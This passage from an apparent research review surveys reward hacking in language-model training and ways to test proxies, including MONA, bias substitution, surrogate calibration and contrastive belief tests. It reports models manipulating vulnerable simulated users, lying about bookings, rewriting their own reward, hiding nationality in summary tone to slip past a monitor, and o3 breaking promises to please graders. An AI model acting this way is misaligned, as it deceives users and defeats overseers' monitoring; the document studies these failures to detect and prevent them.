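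Removing those notes did not solve the problem. When the only difference between users was that gameable ones liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with the notes. When both groups opened with identical messages, it inferred from the conversation who was gameable, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about a paid annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

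Two remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to discard harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began talking users out of booking instead.

The users were simulated, and a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic, so these figures do not estimate how often real training produces manipulation. They do show that training can produce it even when only a few evaluators are vulnerable. Harm to 2% of users would barely show up in an average rating or a test on typical users.

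Larger models are not consistently safer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the users were gameable. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). Larger models exploited them more when a general chatbot gave advice (+0.81) or answered political questions (+0.72). Telling the advice chatbot that it was a therapist removed the positive correlation. Size alone did not explain the protection in the therapy setting, because two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users there about as much as the smallest chat models did.

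There is also limited evidence that models can progress from exploiting feedback to altering the reward itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on an artificial sequence of increasingly easy-to-game tasks. The models then rewrote their own reward function in fewer than 1% of attempts, but neither retraining nor harmlessness training eliminated the behaviour.

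### Shortening the path

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes the incentive to prepare a reward hack in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows, including reward obtained by corrupting a later evaluation. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing the outcome. In the influence diagram, the agent keeps a control incentive on its current state, its current reward and the overseer's approval, but loses it on all later states and rewards.

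In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it received less reward but wrote code that did better on separate tests.

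In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision based only on the summary. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's did not change.

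Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how far into the future each method optimized reward. The hidden signals returned when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the results of decisions by a frozen copy of the model. That change let the summary affect the reward again, through a later decision.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as a flattering answer. It can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and advise better monitoring instead.

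Two papers from 2026 address single answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model answers questions about a solution, and its answers serve as the reward. After long training, the model being trained learned to make this evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, and accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Including known correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) instead labels each training example with a description of how faithful its feedback is. When the model is in use, the method tells it that a high-fidelity monitor is judging it. In a test where the feedback rewarded agreement with the user, this produced better behaviour than ordinary training. The model's answers still affect the reward during training, so the method relies on the model generalising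 correctly from the labels.

### Whether the path can be cut

A person has to observe behaviour before judging it, so a causal path runs from the behaviour through the person's beliefs and preferences to the feedback. Ward and colleagues object for this reason to two ways of helping people give better feedback. An AI assistant that points out errors may make deception harder, but it leaves the path in place and adds an incentive to deceive the assistant. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings have the same weakness, because training on their results gives the model an incentive to disguise its reasoning. The objection also applies to MONA, because its agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge.

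The objection is correct about human judgement, but the strength of the incentive also matters. An expert who reads a transcript the next day can still be persuaded by it, but the tutor has not spent an hour flattering that expert. The model also has less information about the expert than about the student. Some measures need no judge, such as the known answers that prevented the collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*.

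A designer would not want to cut every path from the agent's actions to its reward, since a reward the agent could not affect would teach it nothing. The useful paths are those that pass through the goal, as in the bottleneck condition from *Constructing Goodhart*. For the tutor, one such path runs from the lesson through what the student learns to the quiz score. The company can keep the tutor from choosing the questions or revealing them in the lesson by having someone else choose them afterward, from a collection the tutor has never had access to. The tutor could still raise scores by drilling students in exam technique, so the company would also have to vary the form of the questions.

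## Testing a proxy after it has been optimised

A quiz that the tutor never sees can still fail as a proxy, because the company has only guessed which ways to raise the score the tutor will find. The tutor finds them during training, so the company has to test the proxy on the lessons or answers that the trained policy produces, called the policy-induced distribution. Most benchmarks for reward models instead use an audit set, which is a fixed collection of prompts and answers.

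Lamparth and colleagues warn that suppressing one spurious feature can shift optimisation pressure to another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. They ask whether an audit set could ever reveal it.

### What can happen when a designer removes one bias

Suppose a learned reward r favours long answers. A common repair uses regression on the audit set to estimate how much r rises with each of several features, then subtracts the part due to length:

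r′ = r − gL,

where L is length and g is its regression coefficient. If the designer runs the same regression on r′, the coefficient for length is exactly zero. A check of the audit set that looks only at length is therefore bound to pass.

Lamparth and colleagues judge the repair by comparing a policy trained on r with one trained on r′ on average true reward and on the average of each spurious feature other than length.

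| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The same repair can also be classified in different cells depending on which audit set supplied g. For example, human judges and language-model judges can give different estimates of how much a reward depends on length.

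### Why an audit set cannot tell these outcomes apart

In their main theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from an audit set can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the audit set records the true reward of every answer. This includes ranking accuracy, win rate and correlation with the true reward.

The proof is a small example. Each answer has a length, a confidence level and a quality. The true reward is quality alone, the learned reward is length + confidence + quality, and the repaired reward is confidence + quality. In the audit set, the three features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

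The answers of the reference model, from which training starts, can differ from those in the audit set. Suppose the features have the same means and variances in both, but in the reference model's answers length has a correlation of a with confidence and b with quality. If the features are normally distributed and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, training shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward. Average confidence becomes 1 + a and average quality 1 + b under the original reward, while both become 1 under the repaired reward. The repair changes average confidence by −a and average quality by −b.

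| a | b | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same audit set and the same two rewards, so each score is the same in every row. Only the reference model differs, and the audit set contains no information about it.

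The word "substitution" is slightly misleading here, since confidence falls in the third row. Any change in another spurious feature counts as substitution under the definition, including a fall. With a = −0.5 and b = 0.25, confidence would rise by 0.5 while quality fell, which is closer to what most people mean by the term.

The proof depends on the audit set differing from the reference model's own answers. If the designer draws the audit set from the reference model and knows the weight of the KL penalty, they can reweight those answers to estimate what training will produce. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely writes, and those are the cases that most need testing.

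Scores based on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves all the rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the rewards, so a repair can make training stronger or weaker without altering any ranking.

A second theorem states that also observing the outputs of both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost immediately, because the outcomes are defined by averages over those outputs, but it does establish what to measure. The designer needs the true reward on new outputs and a list of the features that count as spurious, and standard benchmarks include neither.

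### A length penalty that made answers worse

Lamparth and colleagues also produced a harmful case in ordinary training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps against a widely used open reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
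| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (trivia questions with free-form answers) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, so a designer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved the penalty. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

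How it did so is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues think that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, which is plausible because shorter answers have less room for hedging and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. But confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points. Writing less may have directly caused some of the drop in accuracy.

The effect on other features is hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, although this difference in length might suggest that a length penalty would increase it.

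### Published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues then retested two published corrections for length on five reward models. One was Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts the average reward at each length. On a set of general instructions, it cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas a policy has to choose among answers to the same prompt. Suppose hard questions receive long answers and low rewards, while among the answers to any one question the longer ones score higher. The two patterns can cancel out in the pooled data and leave a correlation of zero, but a policy trained on the reward would still learn to write longer answers. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.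 On school maths problems, all five models favoured longer answers. In one case, using a corrected reward to pick the best of several answers lowered accuracy on those problems by 3.6 points.

The same paper surveys 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retest. Twelve others measured an improvement in the trained policy's outputs but did not report how other spurious features changed, which is needed to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure the change in true reward after training. None of the 30 measured the confidence of the trained policy's answers. These gaps leave the evidence compatible with several of the outcomes in the table, but they do not show that the methods failed.

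### Which features count as spurious

The second theorem assumes the list of spurious features is known, but preference data cannot fully determine it. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature causally spurious if it has no direct arrow to the true reward. They can observe only a weaker property, which is whether the average true reward varies with the feature given the prompt and the other features. The two definitions agree only if the data contain enough combinations of features, no hidden common cause affects both features and reward, and no effects cancel out.

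Length may reflect either useful detail or padding, and it will usually count as relevant to quality under the observational definition. So if a repair meant to reduce flattery made answers needlessly long, that change would not count as substitution under the taxonomy.

A related weakness of the usual repairs is that they subtract a regression coefficient rather than a causal effect. If true reward falls afterwards, the designer may have subtracted too much or removed something that contributed to quality. To tell which, Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying several fractions of the coefficient. If some fraction improves true reward, the full correction was too large, and if none does, the feature probably contributed to quality for that policy.

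A policy can also exploit features missing from a fixed list, so a good result shows only that no substitution occurred among the features measured. Comparing averages can miss changes too, because a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and too hesitant on the rest could have the same average confidence as before.

### Calibrating a proxy on a small sample

Testing a policy's outputs requires true outcomes, which are expensive, so designers need methods that work with a small number of them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes one that adapts the surrogate index to settings where language models grade other language models.

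1. Collect true outcomes for a small random sample of one policy's answers.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the outcome from the judge's score. The curve may never fall as the score rises, and it can also take account of length.
3. Generate new answers from each policy under comparison, score them with the judge, and convert the scores into predicted outcomes.
4. For each policy, collect a few true outcomes and check whether the prediction errors average zero. Landesberg and Narayan call this a transport audit.

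If a policy fails the audit, the designer either fits a new curve for it or makes no claim about its average outcome.

The procedure was tested on 4,961 real user prompts and five policies, with GPT-5's verdicts standing in for true outcomes. When GPT-5 graded 5% of the answers, the procedure ordered 99% of pairs of policies correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 grade them all. Averaged over all the sample sizes tried, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly. The usual 95% confidence intervals around raw judge scores never contained the true value in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The curve overestimated the average outcome of one deliberately unhelpful policy by 0.31, and the audit detected the error.

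Reweighting old answers to resemble a new policy's answers worked badly. One standard method ordered only 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, and a stabilised version ordered 47% correctly. The old logs contained too few answers like those the new policies typically wrote. The same shortage limits the audit-set reweighting that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

The benchmark compares models and prompts, not policies trained to raise the judge's score, so the unhelpful policy is fairly easy to detect. The tutoring example is a harder test. A curve fitted to the old tutor's logs predicts that the newly trained tutor will raise learning by 0.85, but learning falls by 0.25, so the average prediction error is −1.10. Individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.67, so testing only 25 students gives a standard error of 0.13, and the company could hardly miss a failure of this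 size.

The same 25 tests can also be used to correct the estimate. Adding their average error to the prediction gives 0.85 − 1.10 = −0.25. If ratings are plentiful, this estimate has a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the average of the 25 test results alone. A misleading proxy can therefore still reduce the number of tests needed to measure the true outcome to a given precision.

But an average can hide harm to a few people, such as the suggestible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations. If the tutor harmed 2% of students by one unit each and was accurate for everyone else, the average error would be −0.02, and the company would need about 4,500 tests to reduce the standard error to half that size.

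### Choosing which outputs to label

A random sample of ordinary answers will seldom include a rare answer that the proxy badly overrates, but training on the proxy will push the model towards it. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs an expert should label if the designer can get only a few labels and wants to correct the judge before the final training run.

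They assume that training on a reward r turns the original model π into

π_r(x) ∝ π(x) exp(k r(x)),

where k measures the strength of optimisation. Let h be the true reward and ρ the distribution from which the designer draws outputs to label. The loss from training on r instead of h, after allowing for the KL penalty, is at most

(k/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r).

The variance measures the corrected judge's remaining errors on outputs drawn from ρ. The factor C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any model that training might plausibly produce to its probability under ρ. C becomes very large if training could make common an output that almost never appears in the labelling sample.

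To make C as small as possible in the worst case, the designer finds the highest probability that any of these plausible models gives to each output, then rescales these figures so that they add up to 1. Dandapanthula and colleagues call the result the envelope. If the judge's errors are limited in size, an output's place in the envelope depends only on its probability s in a model trained on the uncorrected judge. With errors that span at most 1 unit and are otherwise unrestricted, the figure before rescaling is

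s / (s + (1 − s)exp(−k)).

Suppose there are two possible answers, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, and k = 4. The formula gives about 1.00 and 0.36, so after rescaling, the rare answer makes up 26% of the labelling sample instead of 1%. The designer can collect this sample by drawing answers from the judge-trained model and keeping the rarer ones more often.

One experiment used a language model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge that scored the notes rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another model revise the judge's instructions based on those labels, and trained the note-writing model on the revised judge.

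| Writer | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage but hardly improved the notes. The quality scores also came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not from physicians.

In a second experiment, a model answered 58 trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% after. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, but using 256 labels on answers from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling both possible answers to every question took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original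 model. The task clearly shows which answers get labelled, but it does not test how well a judge generalises from those labels, because the researchers corrected the judge only on the answers they had labelled.

The guarantee assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, which Dandapanthula and colleagues admit is usually impossible to verify. The practical lesson, which doesn't depend on this assumption, is that a designer can train a disposable copy on the flawed proxy, look at what it produces, and spend part of the labelling budget on those outputs.

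### Choosing when to pay for an outcome

Sometimes the designer sees the proxy before having to decide whether to measure the goal. For example, the tutoring company receives a rating after each lesson and could then decide whether to test the student. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's result.

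The method is more likely to take a measurement when the candidate policies disagree about what to do in the current case and the surrogate also leaves real doubt about the outcome. For example, testing a student cannot help to choose between candidate tutors who would all have taught the lesson the same way, and it adds little if the rating already predicts the test result precisely.

Selective testing would normally bias the results, so the method corrects for it. Let h be the predicted outcome, Y the true one and ρ the probability of measuring it. The learner records

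h + (Y − h)/ρ

if it measures the outcome, and h if it does not. Suppose h = 0.6, Y = 0.4 and ρ = 0.25. The record is −0.2 a quarter of the time and 0.6 otherwise, which averages 0.4. The average is right even though the prediction was wrong. A bad prediction makes the records noisier but does not turn the surrogate into the goal.

Lee and Kosorok prove that with B measurements in T rounds, the regret relative to the best candidate policy is at most proportional to 1 + √(T/B), ignoring logarithmic terms and factors that do not depend on B. This expression equals 2 when the learner measures every outcome, 3 when it measures a quarter of them and 11 when it measures 1%. No method can avoid the √(T/B) dependence in the worst case.

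A learner can lose much less reward if it sees the surrogate before deciding whether to measure the outcome. In one constructed problem, the surrogate identifies the rare rounds with an informative outcome, though it never indicates which of two actions is better. With 100 measurements in 100,000 rounds, any learner that must decide before seeing the surrogate can lose at least 125 units of reward. A learner that decides afterwards loses at most half a unit, because it waits for the first informative round.

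In an experiment on data from a video app, the surrogate was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the goal was the share of the video they watched. Using the surrogate to decide when to measure the goal helped most when the budget covered 4–8% of rounds. With smaller budgets, the initial measurements used most of the budget, and with larger ones both methods took plenty of measurements. The share watched is also a form of engagement, so the experiment tests the measurement method, not whether users were better off.

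### Testing whether a model follows its grader

All these tests rely on a policy behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that has learned to produce whatever its grader rewards could pass them and behave differently elsewhere. As long as the grader rewards what users want, such a model behaves identically to one that serves users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes.

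They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy learns that graders reward a certain style of code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks. If p₁ is how often the first copy uses the style and p₂ how often the second does, the measure is

log(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − log(p₂/(1 − p₂)).

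A positive value means the model follows the grader, and a negative value means it follows users. Teaching only the grader's preference would not work, because a model might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt is also a problem, since in one transcript a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The researchers checked the method by training three models to please graders, users or the developer's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

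A further test compared versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to follow the grader more, while how they weighed the other parties against each other changed comparatively little. In one task, the model could keep a promise it had made to its supervisor only by leaving the job unfinished.

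| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing | Broke it, believing graders reward honesty | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In the last of these conditions, the documents also stated that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the job, but the late version still kept its promise, acting on what graders reward rather than on what leadership preferred. The late version's 87% was close to the rate before any of this fine-tuning, so nearly all the change came from the belief that graders reward honesty.

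Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues caution that their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested, and that some unnoticed difference between the documents may favour one party. The o3 versions also differed from the released model. But because the test intervenes on the model's beliefs, it is better evidence of what causes the model's behaviour than another set of good scores.

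### A test protocol

1. **Before training, write down how to measure the goal and the smallest loss that would matter.** List the features that the policy can change, including the ones nobody wants it to change.
2. **Reserve some prompts and true-outcome measurements for the final test.** Never use them to build or revise the proxy, or the proxy will come to fit the test.
3. **Train a disposable copy on the proxy.** Label some of its outputs, with extra weight on the rarer ones, and revise the proxy where the labels disagree with it.
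4. **Choose the policies to compare.** Include the untrained model, a policy trained on the old proxy and one trained on the revised proxy. Begin with best-of-n selection, which is cheap, then do a short run of reinforcement learning. Train at three or more strengths, and repeat the comparison from a second starting model of a different lineage, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend.
5. **Measure the goal on a random sample of each policy's outputs.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.25 in learning, the tutoring company would need to test about 310 students per policy. If it uses plentiful ratings to predict the results and corrects the predictions with the tests, about 110 are enough.
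6. **Measure the other features on the same outputs.** For a language model, these should include length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Ignore changes within the margin of error, but expect some false alarms. With five independent features and 95% intervals, at least one will appear to change 23% of the time when nothing has. Read the outputs with the highest proxy scores as well, since they may reveal a feature that is not on the list.
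7. **Repeat the comparison for the groups most likely to suffer harm.** Test more people from small groups, because the overall average says little about them.
8. **Check whether the policy follows its grader.** Use contrastive beliefs if it is possible to fine-tune the model. This matters most after long reinforcement learning against automatic graders.
9. **Decide when to stop.** Increase the strength of training only while the whole confidence interval for the change in the goal stays above zero. If the goal rises at first and then falls, go back to the last strength that passed. If it falls from the weakest setting, as it does for the tutor trained on ratings, stopping earlier will not help and the proxy has to change. If the interval includes both a gain and a loss that would matter, collect more outcomes before releasing the policy. Return to step 4 whenever the proxy, the starting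 model or the users change.
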